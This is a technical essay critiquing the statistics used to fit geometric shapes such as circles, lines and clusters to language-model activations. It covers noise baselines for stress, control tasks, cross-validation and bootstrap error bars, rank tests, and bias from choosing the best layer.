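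Similarly, if the centres of four tight clusters do not all lie in one plane, a linear projection can place them anywhere in three dimensions, including at the corners of a tetrahedron, around a square or along a line. The scores for seasons are consistent with this. In the resampled runs on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, clusters scored 6.85 and a straight line scored 6.31, which correspond to errors of about 3% and 4%. These scores are good evidence that the activations separate the seasons, but weak evidence that the model represents them as equally far apart.

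Two other experiments used concept values with more than one number. In the duration task, each sentence gave a starting date and a length of time. A flat two-dimensional target recovered both, with duration along one axis and day of the year along the other. Fit scores were between 2.17 and 2.60.

The other experiment used prompts that say which cities three people live in and ask who lives closest to one of them. Tiblias and colleagues compared four targets: a flat map, a cylinder, a sphere with straight-line distances through its interior, and a "geodesic" target with distances along the Earth's surface. The sphere scored best in all three main models, with 2.29, 2.14 and 2.25. The flat map scored lowest, between 1.77 and 1.95, and the geodesic target was second or nearly tied for second, between 1.98 and 2.12. They give no standard errors for these scores.

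The sphere's lead over the flat map is informative, because a flat map puts eastern Siberia and Alaska at opposite edges although they are close together. Its lead over the geodesic target is less informative, since both targets describe places on a globe. No set of points in three-dimensional space can have straight-line distances that match all the surface distances, so the geodesic target, like the discrete circle, cannot reach a perfect score.

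Tiblias and colleagues also argue that models change their representations depending on the question. The same three dates formed a ring when the question was who came first, and separate groups when it was about seasons or temperatures. But the concept values used to fit the projection changed along with the question. A projection trained to put dates on a ring and one trained to cluster them by season would produce different shapes even from identical activations. Fitting the same concept values under all three questions would distinguish a change in the model's representations from a change in the projection's target.

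### The argument that the shapes are not artefacts

An appendix to the paper addresses the worry that SMDS might impose these shapes on the data. Tiblias and colleagues report narrow cross-validation error bars on almost every dataset, which they take to confirm that each feature has a preferred shape. They also ran control tasks with shuffled labels, and the fit scores fell to 1.0 or lower. They conclude that SMDS does not impose structure where none exists.

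The control is the more persuasive result. SMDS can fit shuffled labels almost perfectly on the training data, so the collapse on held-out data shows that held-out stress catches this kind of overfitting. But a shuffled control only tests whether the activations carry some information about the concept. If they encode the date in any usable form, the true labels could score better than shuffled ones whether the assumed shape is a circle, a semicircle or a line.

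Narrow error bars are not enough to choose between the shapes, because shapes that fit badly have narrow bars too. In the resampled runs on dates in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.268 with a standard error of 0.004, and clusters, which describe the calendar poorly, scored 0.462 with a standard error of 0.001.

### Close scores and missing shapes

Tiblias and colleagues acknowledge that the scores for different shapes are often close. In the same runs on dates, the discrete circle scored 2.21, the semicircle 2.15 and the line 1.85. Typical errors were therefore about 32% for the circle and 34% for the semicircle. These two shapes differ in a basic way, since December is next to January on a circle but as far from it as possible on a semicircle. Cross-validation could not separate the best shape from its nearest rivals on most tasks, so they used 500 rounds of resampling to choose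 between them.

One explanation they offer is that no single best shape exists. A model might keep several arrangements of the same dates in different directions of its activations and use whichever suits the task. SMDS trains a separate projection for each target, so it could find a ring in some directions and an arch in others. If so, the ranking would show which arrangement is cleanest, and a near-tie would itself be a finding. Tiblias and colleagues say that researchers who fail to isolate one shape should form new hypotheses, including ones in which several geometries coexist.

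The true shape may also be missing from the list. If dates lay on an ellipse, or on a ring with the summer months bunched together, the circle might still beat the other six candidates, and the ranking would not reveal the mismatch. The mismatch would keep the stress above zero however much data the researcher collected. Noise in the activations has the same effect, though, so a score of 2.5 could indicate a noisy circle or a different shape without noise.

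For durations, the logarithmic spacing of the examples remains a possible cause of the result. The prompts use 38 expressions, from "1 day" to "4 years", and 22 of them describe a month or less. On a linear scale, those 22 would fall within the first 2% of the range, but a logarithmic scale spreads them out. Testing durations spaced evenly between one day and four years would help show whether the models themselves compress time.

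UKP Lab, the research group behind the paper, provides a software package called *Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling* that automates the whole search and prints the "best matching shape". UKP Lab warns users that an average score cannot establish that one shape is statistically better than another, and supplies separate tests for that. The example in the documentation uses 100 rows of random numbers with random labels. The program would name a best match even for this data, because one of the shapes on the list always ranks first.

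## The stress that noise reaches

A fit score means little until a researcher knows what score the same analysis would give if the activations carried no information about the concept. On held-out data, this noise level is usually not zero, and it depends on the target shape. For a circle it is about 1, which corresponds to typical distance errors of about 60%. Some published differences between the scores of different shapes are no larger than the differences between their noise levels.

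### Control tasks

The usual way to find a baseline is to randomise the labels and repeat the analysis. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this idea for probes trained to read a word's part of speech, such as noun or adjective, from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag for every occurrence of the word. The tags have nothing to do with grammar, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

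Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy "selectivity". A linear probe got 97.2% of the real tags and 71.2% of the control tags right, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% of the real tags right but also 92.8% of the control tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5 points. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered control accuracy to 80.6% but reduced real accuracy by only 0.1 points. ELMo's first layer gave slightly better real accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Part of the first layer's lead may therefore come from how easily a probe can recognise individual words there.

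*Understanding AI from the Inside* still presents selectivity as the baseline for probes, but other papers criticise the measure. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) repeated a control task on a network with random weights, and control accuracy dropped substantially, which would not happen if it depended only on the probe's capacity to memorise. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task can be trivial, because a lookup table of the training words would solve it optimally without any learned weights.

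Tiblias and colleagues cite Hewitt and Liang for their own control, but it tests something different. They shuffled the labels for each task and reran SMDS with five folds, using the shape that had fitted the true labels best. In Hewitt and Liang's control, a word keeps its random tag in the test data, so memorising helps. After a plain shuffle, the training labels give no clue to the held-out labels, so memorising can't help and the score shows only what noise reaches. (A closer equivalent would give every prompt about 10 March the same wrong date.)

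The table gives the fit scores with shuffled labels. The numbers in brackets show how far each score fell below the score with true labels.

| Task | Shape | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | gemma-2-2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date | circle | 0.995 (−0.932) | 0.855 (−2.075) | 0.806 (−1.563) |
| Season | clusters | 0.998 (−4.509) | 0.956 (−7.205) | 0.858 (−6.308) |
| Warm or cold month | clusters | 0.376 (−5.669) | 0.332 (−7.010) | 0.211 (−6.111) |
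| Duration | logarithmic line | 0.513 (−2.490) | 0.519 (−2.083) | 0.445 (−2.059) |
| Historical event | semicircle | 0.722 (−1.248) | 0.740 (−0.801) | 0.482 (−1.168) |
| Frequency | logarithmic line | 0.523 (−2.888) | 0.502 (−3.150) | 0.235 (−3.470) |
| Time of day | circle (gemma: semicircle) | 0.987 (−0.223) | 0.978 (−0.066) | 0.683 (−0.468) |
| Part of day | clusters | 0.961 (−4.710) | 1.000 (−6.869) | 0.902 (−6.487) |

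Most of the drops are large, but the true-label scores they imply are lower than those in the ten-fold results. For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, for example, the implied score is 1.93 instead of 2.50. The paper does not explain the difference.

The shuffled scores also vary by shape. In Llama-3.2-3B they are close to 1 for circles and four clusters, 0.7 for a semicircle, 0.5 for lines and 0.4 for two clusters. Shuffling left no information to fit in any of these cases, so something else must cause the differences.

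### Calculating the noise level

Tiblias and colleagues do not calculate a noise level, but the stress formula is simple enough to derive one. Take a random pair of held-out samples, and let d be their ideal distance and a the distance between their projections. Writing E for the average over many pairs, the stress is

S = E[(a − d)²] / E[d²] = 1 + E[a²]/E[d²] − 2E[ad]/E[d²].

If the projection carries no information about the labels, a and d are independent and E[ad] = E[a]E[d]. Define two quantities:

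- c = √(E[a²]/E[d²]), the size of the projected picture relative to the target
- r = E[a]E[d] / √(E[a²]E[d²])

The stress is then S = 1 + c² − 2cr. It is lowest when c = r, where it equals 1 − r².

r² is the product of two fractions, E[d]²/E[d²] for the target distances and E[a]²/E[a²] for the distances in the projected noise. Each fraction equals 1 when all its distances are the same and falls as they become more varied. Noise scores above zero because a random arrangement of points, at the right scale, roughly matches the average target distance. The error is smaller when the target distances are similar to one another.

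For dates spread evenly around a circle of radius 1, the average distance is 4/π, or 1.27, and the average squared distance is 2. The evenness is therefore 8/π², or 0.81. Projected noise usually forms a bell curve along each axis, and a round, bell-shaped cloud in two dimensions has an evenness of π/4, or 0.79. The product of the two evenness values is 2/π, or 0.64, so the lowest stress is 0.36 and the highest fit score is 1.01.

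The same calculation for other targets gives these values:

| Target | Evenness of ideal distances | Evenness of projected noise | Lowest stress | Highest fit score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Four equal clusters | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.36 | 1.01 |
| Semicircle | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.75 |
| Line with evenly spread values | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Two equal clusters | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.68 | 0.38 |

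How evenly the noise spreads depends on how many axes the target uses. A line uses one axis, as do two clusters, while a circle uses two and four clusters use three. A semicircle also uses two, but it is wider than it is tall, and a projection fitted to it stretches noise in the same proportions.

The published controls agree well with these figures. For Llama-3.2-3B, the controls scored 0.995 for dates, 0.998 for seasons and 0.376 for warm and cold months, against calculated values of 1.01, 1.01 and 0.38. The semicircle controls for historical events reached 0.72 and 0.74 in two of the models, against a calculated 0.75. The 38 duration expressions in the prompts are not quite evenly spread on a logarithmic scale. If they are equally common, noise can score at most 0.53, and the controls scored 0.51, 0.52 and 0.45. All 24 controls fall below the calculated values, so the target shape explains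 most of the pattern.

The formula also shows that a ring shape alone adds little to the fit score. Suppose a projection placed every held-out date exactly on a circle of the right size, but in random order. Both sets of distances would have an evenness of 0.81, so the stress would be 0.34 and the fit score 1.07. A shapeless cloud can score 1.01, so nearly all of any improvement on that score has to come from putting the dates in the right places.

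### The size of the picture

The calculated scores hold only if the projected noise has the best size, c = r. For any other size, the stress rises by (c − r)². The date control for gemma-2-2b scored 0.806, which is a stress of 0.447 instead of the calculated 0.363. The difference implies that its typical projected distance was 0.51 or 1.09 times the typical ideal distance, while the best ratio for noise is 0.80.

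The size of c depends on the activations. If they were independent Gaussian noise with the same variance in every direction, a fit to n samples with d > n coordinates would give c² ≈ n/(d − n). With 400 training samples and 3,072 coordinates, c would be about 0.39 and the fit score for a circle about 0.63. With the same number of samples and 500 coordinates, c would be about 2 and the score about −0.6. The noise level for the same circle can therefore be quite different in different models or layers.

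This problem is more serious in other uses of stress. Researchers often compare methods for drawing high-dimensional data by their normalized stress, the square root of the same kind of ratio, even though each method produces pictures in its own units. Smelser, Gunaratne and colleagues (2025), in *How Scale Breaks "Normalized Stress" and KL Divergence*, point out that this measure has no upper limit and that resizing the pictures can change their ranking.

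In *"Normalized Stress" is Not Normalized*, Smelser, Miller and Kobourov (2024) used 22 datasets to compare multidimensional scaling, which minimises stress, with t-SNE, which preserves neighbourhoods, and with points placed at random. After they enlarged every picture tenfold, the random points had the lowest stress in 79.2% of cases.

Their remedy is to multiply all the projected distances by α = Σad/Σa², the factor that minimizes the stress. (The 2024 paper mistakenly prints Σd² in the denominator.) With this correction, the three methods came out in the expected order in 90.8% of cases, whatever the size of the pictures. Smelser and colleagues also ranked five methods from an earlier survey, using pictures of 17 datasets from that survey. t-SNE came last on about 70% of the datasets without the correction and second on about 70% with it.

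SMDS is less exposed to this problem because its regression targets have a fixed size and its projections are not in arbitrary units. But a projection can still be the wrong size on held-out data. In the resampled runs, the discrete circle scored −0.481 on the frequency task in the base version of Qwen2.5-3B. That corresponds to a stress of about 1.6, which is worse than placing every point in the same spot. Rescaling would prevent such results and make the noise level exactly 1 − r², whatever the size of the projected noise. The differences between shapes would remain, because they come from r.

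### Older tables of stress for random data

Psychologists ran into the same problem in the 1960s, when they began to use multidimensional scaling to draw maps from people's judgements of similarity. The computer always returned a map and a stress value, but they had no statistical test for whether the value was good. In *A monte carlo investigation of the statistical significance of Kruskal's nonmetric scaling procedure*, Klahr (1969) scaled many sets of random data to see how often they appeared to have structure. With six or seven points, a good fit in two or more dimensions was very likely. Stenson and Knoll published stress values for random rankings in the same year, and Spence and Ogilvie published more simulations in 1973.

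Borg (2020), in *Data Fit (Stress) vs. Model Fit (Recovery) in Multidimensional Scaling*, gives modern values for the average stress of random data in two-dimensional maps. When the method uses only the order of the dissimilarities, the average is 0.060 with 6 points, 0.190 with 10, 0.338 with 30 and 0.396 with 100. Borg also quotes a rule of thumb that "anything under 0.10 is excellent", which an average map of six random points would meet.

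These tables do not apply to held-out stress in SMDS. They use Kruskal's version of stress, which takes a square root, so 0.396 corresponds to 0.157 on the scale used by Tiblias and colleagues. More importantly, they describe maps evaluated on the same data they were fitted to. Every point in such a map can move freely, so a map of a few points can match almost any set of dissimilarities, and the stress that noise reaches depends heavily on the number of points. Held-out points cannot adjust to their labels, and the stress that noise reaches on them depends mainly on the target.

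Another of Borg's benchmarks does apply here. He compared pairs of unrelated random maps using the congruence coefficient, Σad/√(Σa²Σd²), which is the same as r with the averages taken over actual pairs of points. For maps of 100 points, the average coefficient was 0.816. The formula for r gives the same value for points scattered evenly over a square. Borg warns that the coefficient is often large for random maps and could mislead a naive user.

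### Shapes with a head start

Raw fit scores favour circles over lines, because noise alone can score up to 1.01 on a circle and 0.55 on a line. In the resampled runs of the time-of-day task on Llama-3.1-8B, the circle scored 1.248, the semicircle 1.075 and the line 0.837. The circle leads the line by 0.41, but noise of the ideal size would give it a lead of 0.46. After subtracting the calculated noise levels, the circle drops from first to last, with 0.24 compared with 0.28 for the line and 0.32 for the semicircle.

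The circle is still the best shape for Qwen2.5-3B on this task, as the paper lists it, but the evidence for any structure is weak. The line's score of 0.557 is almost exactly the noise level. The circle scored 1.134 in the resampled runs, and in the control experiment its score was only 0.066 higher with the true times than with shuffled times.

Dates are a harder case. All the scores are far above noise, so the activations clearly carry information about the date. But in Llama-3.2-3B the circle's lead over the line is again 0.41 (2.268 against 1.854), and subtracting the noise levels would put the semicircle first with 1.39, the line second with 1.30 and the circle third with 1.26. A higher raw score for the circle is therefore not enough to establish that dates lie on a circle. The subtraction does not show that they lie on a semicircle either, because Engels and colleagues found rings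 for months with PCA, which cannot take the shape from the labels.

Subtracting noise levels is only a rough correction. The calculated values assume that the projected noise is bell-shaped and has the ideal size, and either assumption can fail in a particular layer. A circle's geometric advantage over a line also grows as the fit improves, from about 0.46 in pure noise to about 0.69 when the fit is very good. The second value applies when a projection leaves the same small fraction of the variance unexplained on every axis of its target. A circle splits its variance equally between two axes, and only the part of an error along the line between two samples changes their distance much. The circle's stress is therefore about half the line's, which raises its fit score by about 0.69.

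A null distribution for each shape would be a better baseline. To produce one, a researcher would shuffle the labels many times, perhaps a thousand, and repeat the whole analysis each time, including the choice of the best layer. This would show how high noise can score on each shape and how much that score varies. The baseline would then automatically account for the size of the projected noise and the spread of the labels. Tiblias and colleagues report one control score per model and task, only for the best-scoring shape and without error bars.

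They report a little more for the experiment that recovered both the length and the starting date of an event. True labels scored between 2.17 and 2.60 in the three models, and shuffled labels scored between 0.47 and 0.52. A Wilcoxon test, which compares paired results by rank, gave p = 0.031 for each model. That is 1/32, the smallest value a one-sided test can give with five pairs. If each pair came from one of five folds, the test would have given the same p-value for a much smaller difference, as long as the true labels scored higher in every fold.

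Even a full null distribution can only show whether a shape fits better than noise. To choose between a circle and a line, a researcher could simulate activations in which dates lie on a line, with enough noise to match the line's observed score, and then fit a circle to them. If the circle often scored as well as it does on the real activations, its higher score there would not be evidence against the line.

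### Targets with a ceiling and targets without distances

Some targets also limit how high a score can go. For the discrete circle with four seasons, even a perfect copy of the target positions scores only 2.86, because no set of points, in any number of dimensions, has exactly the ideal distances. With one sample per season, the eigenvalues of the double-centred table are 2, 2, 0 and −1, and a negative eigenvalue means an exact fit is impossible. Classical scaling discards the negative eigenvalue and returns a square whose sides are too long.

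On the part-of-day task, which also has four labels, the discrete circle scored 2.83 to 3.03. Scores slightly above 2.86 are possible because classical scaling does not minimise stress. Tsang and Pereira (2014), in *Taking all positive eigenvectors is suboptimal in classical multidimensional scaling*, explain that classical scaling matches the centred distances instead of the true ones. Shrinking the square brings its sides closer to the right length but makes its diagonals too short. A square 3% smaller scores about 3.05, and one 15% smaller scores about 3.55, the highest score possible for a square. A regression on noisy activations can easily shrink its predictions by a few per cent, so slightly noisy activations could score higher on this target than perfect ones.

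Extra dimensions do not necessarily help with such targets. In *How can classical multidimensional scaling go wrong?*, Sonthalia, Van Buskirk and colleagues (2021) prove a formula for the error of classical scaling, which implies that when many eigenvalues are negative, adding dimensions first lowers the error and then raises it. The same concern applies to the "geodesic" target for cities, which uses distances along the Earth's surface. Before using any activations, a researcher can check for a ceiling by computing the target positions from the labels and measuring their stress against the ideal distances.

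The circle's score of 0 on the warm-or-cold task comes from a target in which every distance is zero. The labels 0 and 1 fall on the same point of the circle, so the stress formula divides by zero and the result is undefined for any projection and any activations. The published table still reports a standard error of 0.000 for this score in all seven models, the narrowest error bars in the table.

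## What cross-validation error bars measure

The error bars in manifold analysis usually come from splitting one set of activations many times and measuring how much the score changes between splits. These bars tend to be too narrow, because every split reuses the same activations, and more repetitions shrink them further without adding data. In the SMDS experiments of Tiblias and colleagues, a standard correction widens the bars by a factor of about 2.6 for cross-validation and, by a rougher estimate, 17 for resampling, which leaves some of the score differences between shapes too small to trust.

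### What varies between folds

In ten-fold cross-validation on 500 activations, each projection is fitted to 450 activations and tested on the other 50. The ten scores are correlated even though the test folds don't overlap. Any two training sets share 400 activations, so the ten projections are similar. Each activation tested in one fold is also used to fit the projections for the other nine, so one unusual activation affects nine of the ten fits.

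Stress compares distances between pairs of points, and those distances are not independent. Fifty test activations form 1,225 pairs, and each activation belongs to 49 of them, so a single badly projected activation affects 4% of the distances. The 1,225 distances therefore carry far less information than 1,225 independent measurements would. Tiblias and colleagues avoid this problem by treating each fold as one score.

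They also repeat the ten-fold procedure five times with new random splits, which gives 50 scores. One round covers only about 10% of the 124,750 possible pairs, because it compares activations only within the same fold, while five rounds cover about 40%. Repeating the procedure also averages out the effect of which activations landed in the same fold, but not the effect of which 500 activations the researcher collected.

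### A shift that the folds do not reveal

In the earlier five-fold example, the errors averaged 0.32, with a standard error of about 0.02. Suppose the activations happened to be unusually clean, and a typical dataset would have given errors 0.05 higher in every fold. The spread between folds, and therefore the error bar, would be the same for both datasets, so the researcher couldn't tell from the five errors that their average was 0.05 lower than typical.

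The algebra is short. Let v be the variance of one fold's score over repeated samples of data, and c the covariance between two folds' scores. The average of k scores has variance

v/k + (k − 1)c/k,

but the usual formula, which divides the observed variance between folds by k, estimates (v − c)/k. It is too low by exactly c. Estimating c from one dataset is the difficult part. The average product of two folds' scores is μ² + c, where μ is the true mean score, and a single dataset offers no general way to separate the two terms.

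*No Unbiased Estimator of the Variance of K-Fold Cross-Validation* (Bengio and Grandvalet, 2004) proved that no estimator of this variance is unbiased for every possible distribution of the data. The theorem still allows slightly biased approximations and estimators that work under extra assumptions.

The best-known approximation comes from Nadeau and Bengio (1999), in *Inference for the Generalization Error*. They studied repeated random splits with n₁ training samples and n₂ test samples, and approximated the correlation between two scores by the share of the data in the test set, n₂/(n₁ + n₂). With that correlation, the variance of an average over J splits is

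(1/J + n₂/n₁) × s²,

where s is the standard deviation of the J scores. The usual formula has only the 1/J. For ten folds repeated five times, J is 50 and n₂/n₁ is 1/9, so 0.02 becomes 0.131 and the error bar widens by √6.56, or about 2.6 times.

| Procedure | Usual error bar | Corrected error bar | Widening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 folds, once | 0.45 s | 0.67 s | 1.5 times |
| 10 folds, once | 0.32 s | 0.46 s | 1.5 times |
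| 10 folds, 5 repeats | 0.14 s | 0.36 s | 2.6 times |
| 10 folds, 50 repeats | 0.04 s | 0.34 s | 7.5 times |
| 500 bootstrap rounds (rough analogue) | 0.04 s | 0.76 s | 17 times |

The usual error bar shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds repeats. The corrected bar for ten folds never falls below s/3, because n₂/n₁ stays at 1/9 regardless of the number of repeats.

The correction is a rule of thumb that assumes the correlation depends only on the sizes of the training and test sets, not on the data or the method. It was also derived for independent random splits, whereas the folds within one round of cross-validation never overlap. Nadeau and Bengio's other estimator avoids guessing the correlation by deliberately overestimating the variance. For SMDS, a researcher could split the 500 activations into two halves and run the whole analysis separately on each. The two scores share no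 data, so half their squared difference, averaged over many random halvings, estimates the variance with 250 activations, which should be higher than the variance with 500.

### Which error the average estimates

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, proved that for linear models fitted by ordinary least squares, cross-validation estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, not the error of the particular model that was fitted. They found the same behaviour in most popular alternatives, including the bootstrap. A researcher who plans to steer or monitor a model with one particular projection W wants to know how well that W will work on new inputs, and can easily misread even a correct error bar as describing this.

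SMDS uses ridge regression with more weights than samples, so the proof does not cover it directly, but the distinction still applies. A fit score averaged over 50 splits describes 50 different projections, none of which is the one a researcher would get by fitting all 500 activations. To measure one particular projection W, the researcher can freeze it and score it on new prompts.

Bates and colleagues also found that the standard confidence intervals can have coverage far below the intended level, meaning that "95%" intervals contain the true error much less than 95% of the time. Their remedy is a form of nested cross-validation, which estimates how wrong cross-validation tends to be by running it inside itself:

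1. Hold out one fold and run ordinary cross-validation on the remaining data, which gives an estimate of the error.
2. Fit the method to all the remaining data and compute the average error on the held-out fold.
3. Square the difference between the two figures. This contains the error of the cross-validation estimate plus the noise in the held-out average.
4. Estimate that noise from the spread of errors within the held-out fold, and subtract it.
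5. Repeat for every fold and for many random splits, and average the results.

In many of their examples, this produced intervals with approximately the right coverage where the usual intervals failed. Step 4 needs care when the error measure is stress, because each error belongs to a pair of points. A researcher could recompute the fold's stress with one activation left out at a time, which removes all the distances involving that activation together.

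### Five hundred resamples of the same activations

Tiblias and colleagues broke ties between shapes with 500 rounds of resampling, a form of the bootstrap. In each round, they drew a training set of the original size from the activations with replacement, so some activations appeared more than once and others not at all. They then computed the stress on the activations left out. With 500 activations, a round leaves out about 184 on average and trains on the other 316.

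In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the circle scored 2.268 ± 0.004 on dates and the discrete circle scored 2.211 ± 0.005. The gap is 0.057, or about nine standard errors if the two bars are independent and correct. Tiblias and colleagues say the narrow intervals make the results statistically significant for all models and tasks.

The width of a bootstrap error bar depends on whether the researcher divides the standard deviation of the resampled scores by the square root of the number of rounds. The undivided standard deviation is the usual bootstrap estimate of the standard error. Dividing it by √500 estimates only how far the average of 500 rounds is likely to be from the average of infinitely many rounds on the same data.

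The sizes of the published bars suggest that Tiblias and colleagues divided the standard deviation by the square root of the number of scores. On the season task, the bars from 50 cross-validation scores are between 3.6 and 6 times as wide as the bootstrap bars, across the seven models that have both. Each cross-validation fold tests 50 activations, compared with 184 for the bootstrap, so its scores should vary about 1.9 times as much. The ratio would therefore be near 1.9 if both sets of bars were plain standard deviations, and near 6 if they were standard deviations divided by √50 and √500 respectively.

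Undoing the division turns 0.004 into 0.09. The analogue of Nadeau and Bengio's correction gives a similar figure. With 184 test activations and 316 distinct training activations, n₂/n₁ is 0.58, so the correction replaces 1/500 with 0.584. This makes the bars about 17 times wider, at 0.07 for the circle and 0.09 for the discrete circle. The calculation is rough because they did not design their approximation for training sets with duplicates. With these bars, the gap of 0.057 is only about half a standard error.

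The comparison may be stronger than the separate error bars suggest, because both shapes are scored on the same resamples. If a resample contains noisy activations, both scores fall and the difference between them may hardly change, which would make the standard error of the difference smaller. The gap of 0.057 would reach two standard errors if the two scores had a correlation of about 0.96. Paired differences would settle the question, but Tiblias and colleagues do not report them.

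UKP Lab's *Hour Manifold Discovery Experiment*, a February 2026 demonstration of its SMDS software, shows how much the correlation between two shapes' fold scores can vary. It fitted shapes to GPT-2's activations for times of day, using five separately generated sets of 240 sentences, and printed the score for every fold. On the third set, the scores of the two leading shapes had a correlation of 0.97 across the five folds, largely because both did badly on the same fold. On the first set, the correlation was −0.53. Pairing scores by fold can therefore help a great deal or not at all, and five folds are too few to measure its effect well.

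Larger gaps remain clear after the correction, even without pairing. The circle led the straight line by 0.41 on dates, more than three of the widened standard errors. Its lead of 0.12 over the semicircle is about one widened standard error. The circle's higher noise level is a separate problem that a better error bar doesn't fix.

The two procedures also produce different winners in some cases. For dates in the base version of Llama-3.2-3B, the discrete circle ranked first under cross-validation, with 2.116, while the ordinary circle ranked first under the bootstrap, with 1.862 against 1.841. For times of day in gemma-2-2b-it, the semicircle ranked first under cross-validation and the circle ranked first under the bootstrap, by 1.184 to 1.091. That last gap is about 16 standard errors according to the printed bars, but resampling the same model's activations in a different way reversed it.

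The error bars also don't cover the difference between cross-validation and bootstrap scores. The date circle in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct scored 2.50 in cross-validation and 2.268 in the bootstrap, a difference of 58 times the reported standard error. One likely reason is that each bootstrap round trains on fewer distinct activations. Both averages can be correct, but they describe fits to different amounts of data.

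### Rank tests

To decide which shapes were significantly better, Tiblias and colleagues used two tests based on ranks. The Friedman test ranks the shapes from best to worst in every block, where a block is one set of conditions under which all the shapes compete. It then checks whether the average ranks differ more than they would if every ordering were equally likely. If they do, the Nemenyi test compares individual shapes. It declares two of them different if their average ranks differ by more than a critical difference,

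CD = q √(k(k + 1)/(6N)),

where k is the number of shapes, N is the number of blocks, and q is a constant that depends on k and the significance level. For seven shapes at the 5% level, q is 2.949.

The documentation of jMetal, a software library for comparing optimisation algorithms, defines N as the number of problems or datasets on which the methods were tested, so a researcher who wants a larger N has to find more of them. When the blocks are folds or resamples, a researcher can increase N by splitting or resampling the same data more times, without adding any prompts. Going from 50 blocks to 500 in this way reduces the critical difference from 1.27 to 0.40.

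This matters a great deal for close competitors. If one shape came first in every block and another came second in every block, their average ranks would differ by 1. That difference isn't significant with 50 blocks, but it is with 82 or more. With 500 blocks, a lead is significant even if the leader beats the runner-up in only 71% of blocks, provided the two always take the top two places.

Sampling luck can easily produce such a majority. Suppose two shapes fit the model's representations equally well in general, but one fits slightly better in the 500 activations the researcher collected. Most resamples will favour that shape too, because they are drawn from the same 500 activations. If the scores are roughly bell-shaped and the correction above is about right, one of the two shapes would reach the 71% threshold in about half of all datasets, even though the test's false positive rate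 is supposed to be at most 5%.

Treating the seven models as the blocks, after averaging the resamples within each, would be more defensible. The critical difference would then be 3.4, so a shape that ranked first in every model could be separated only from shapes with an average rank of 4.4 or worse. Even this test would be too lenient, because three of the seven models are base versions of others on the list and so aren't fully independent of them. The agreement between models is still evidence. The logarithmic line ranked first on the duration task in every model, which resampling within one model could not have guaranteed.

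The Wilcoxon test in the experiment on two-part durations has a similar weakness. Its p-value of 1/32 is the lowest possible for five pairs. If the labels made no difference, all 2⁵ = 32 patterns of results would be equally likely, and only one favours the true labels in all five pairs. If the pairs are folds, splitting the same activations into ten folds could have lowered the p-value to 1/1,024.

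UKP Lab's software includes the same pair of tests, and its example uses ten repeats of five-fold cross-validation. Users choose the number of repeats, and they can usually produce a winner by raising it enough.

### Choosing the best layer and shape

The error bars discussed so far are for a single shape at a single layer, but published scores are usually the best from many combinations of shape and layer. Llama-3.2-3B has 28 layers, and Tiblias and colleagues fitted seven shapes at three token positions, which makes 588 combinations for each task. The highest-scoring combination has probably benefited from some luck as well as a good fit, so its score tends to be too high.

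Suppose one shape fits equally well at all 28 layers, and the score at each layer has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.06. The highest of the 28 scores would on average be about two standard deviations, or 0.12, above the true value. In practice the errors are correlated, because each layer adds its output to the activations from earlier layers and the researcher uses the same prompts throughout. If the errors at any two layers had a correlation of 0.9, the excess would fall to about 0.04, which is still comparable to the gap between the circle and the discrete circle on dates.

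Cross-validation does not remove this excess if the researcher uses the same held-out scores to choose the winner and to report its performance, because the held-out samples have then influenced the choice. The researcher chooses from the same number of layers for every shape, which makes the comparison between shapes fairer, but shapes with noisier scores still gain more from taking the maximum.

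One remedy is nested selection, which puts the search inside the cross-validation. (The nested method of Bates and colleagues solves a different problem.) The researcher sets aside one outer fold, uses cross-validation on the remaining data to choose the layer and shape, refits that combination, and scores it on the outer fold. Repeating this for every outer fold gives a fair estimate of how well the whole search performs and shows how often each shape wins. If the circle wins in five outer folds and the semicircle in the other five, the data can't distinguish between them. Ten wins out of ten would be weaker evidence than it sounds, because the training sets overlap heavily.

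A permutation test based on the maximum answers a different question, whether the best score is higher than a search through noise would produce. It extends the repeated shuffling described earlier to the choice of shape as well as layer:

1. In each shuffle, use the same shuffled concept values at every layer, and record the score of every combination.
2. Express each score, real or shuffled, as a number of standard deviations above the average shuffled score for the same combination. This prevents shapes with high noise levels from dominating.
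3. Record the highest standardised score in each shuffle, and compare the highest real one with these maxima.

If 9 of 1,000 shuffled searches match or exceed the real maximum, the p-value is (9 + 1)/(1,000 + 1), or about 0.01. The test accounts for the number of combinations and the correlations between layers without needing a formula for either. The slowest part of the ridge formula to compute, X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹, doesn't involve the labels, so the researcher can compute it once for each fold and layer and reuse it in every shuffle. Like any shuffled-label control, the test can't show which shape is right.

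### Fresh prompts

New data are the most direct check on both sampling luck and selection. The researcher chooses a layer and a shape using one set of prompts, freezes both, and scores them on prompts generated afterwards. This takes little effort in experiments like those of Tiblias and colleagues, because the prompts come from templates. They had 1,992 prompts about dates but used at most 500 activations in each search. A model that answered half of the prompts correctly would have left almost 500 activations unused.

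Repeating a comparison on separate prompt sets can show whether the ranking changes, as it did in UKP Lab's experiment with times of day. The experiment compared 16 shapes, including circles, spirals, figures of eight and a trefoil knot, a closed loop tangled through itself in three dimensions. The knot ranked first on the first, second and fourth sets of prompts, and a spiral ranked first on the third. The knot's lead in score over the spiral on these four sets was 0.019, 0.024, −0.016 and 0.018.

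These four leads come from separately generated sentences, so the ordinary standard error formula suits them much better than it suits folds. The average lead is 0.011 with a standard error of 0.009, which is weak evidence for the knot over the spiral, although the knot was ahead in three of the four sets. The sets share sentence templates and the same 24 hours, so this error bar covers only new sentences of the same type. Whether cross-validation tests a fit on concept values outside the training data depends on how the researcher splits those values.

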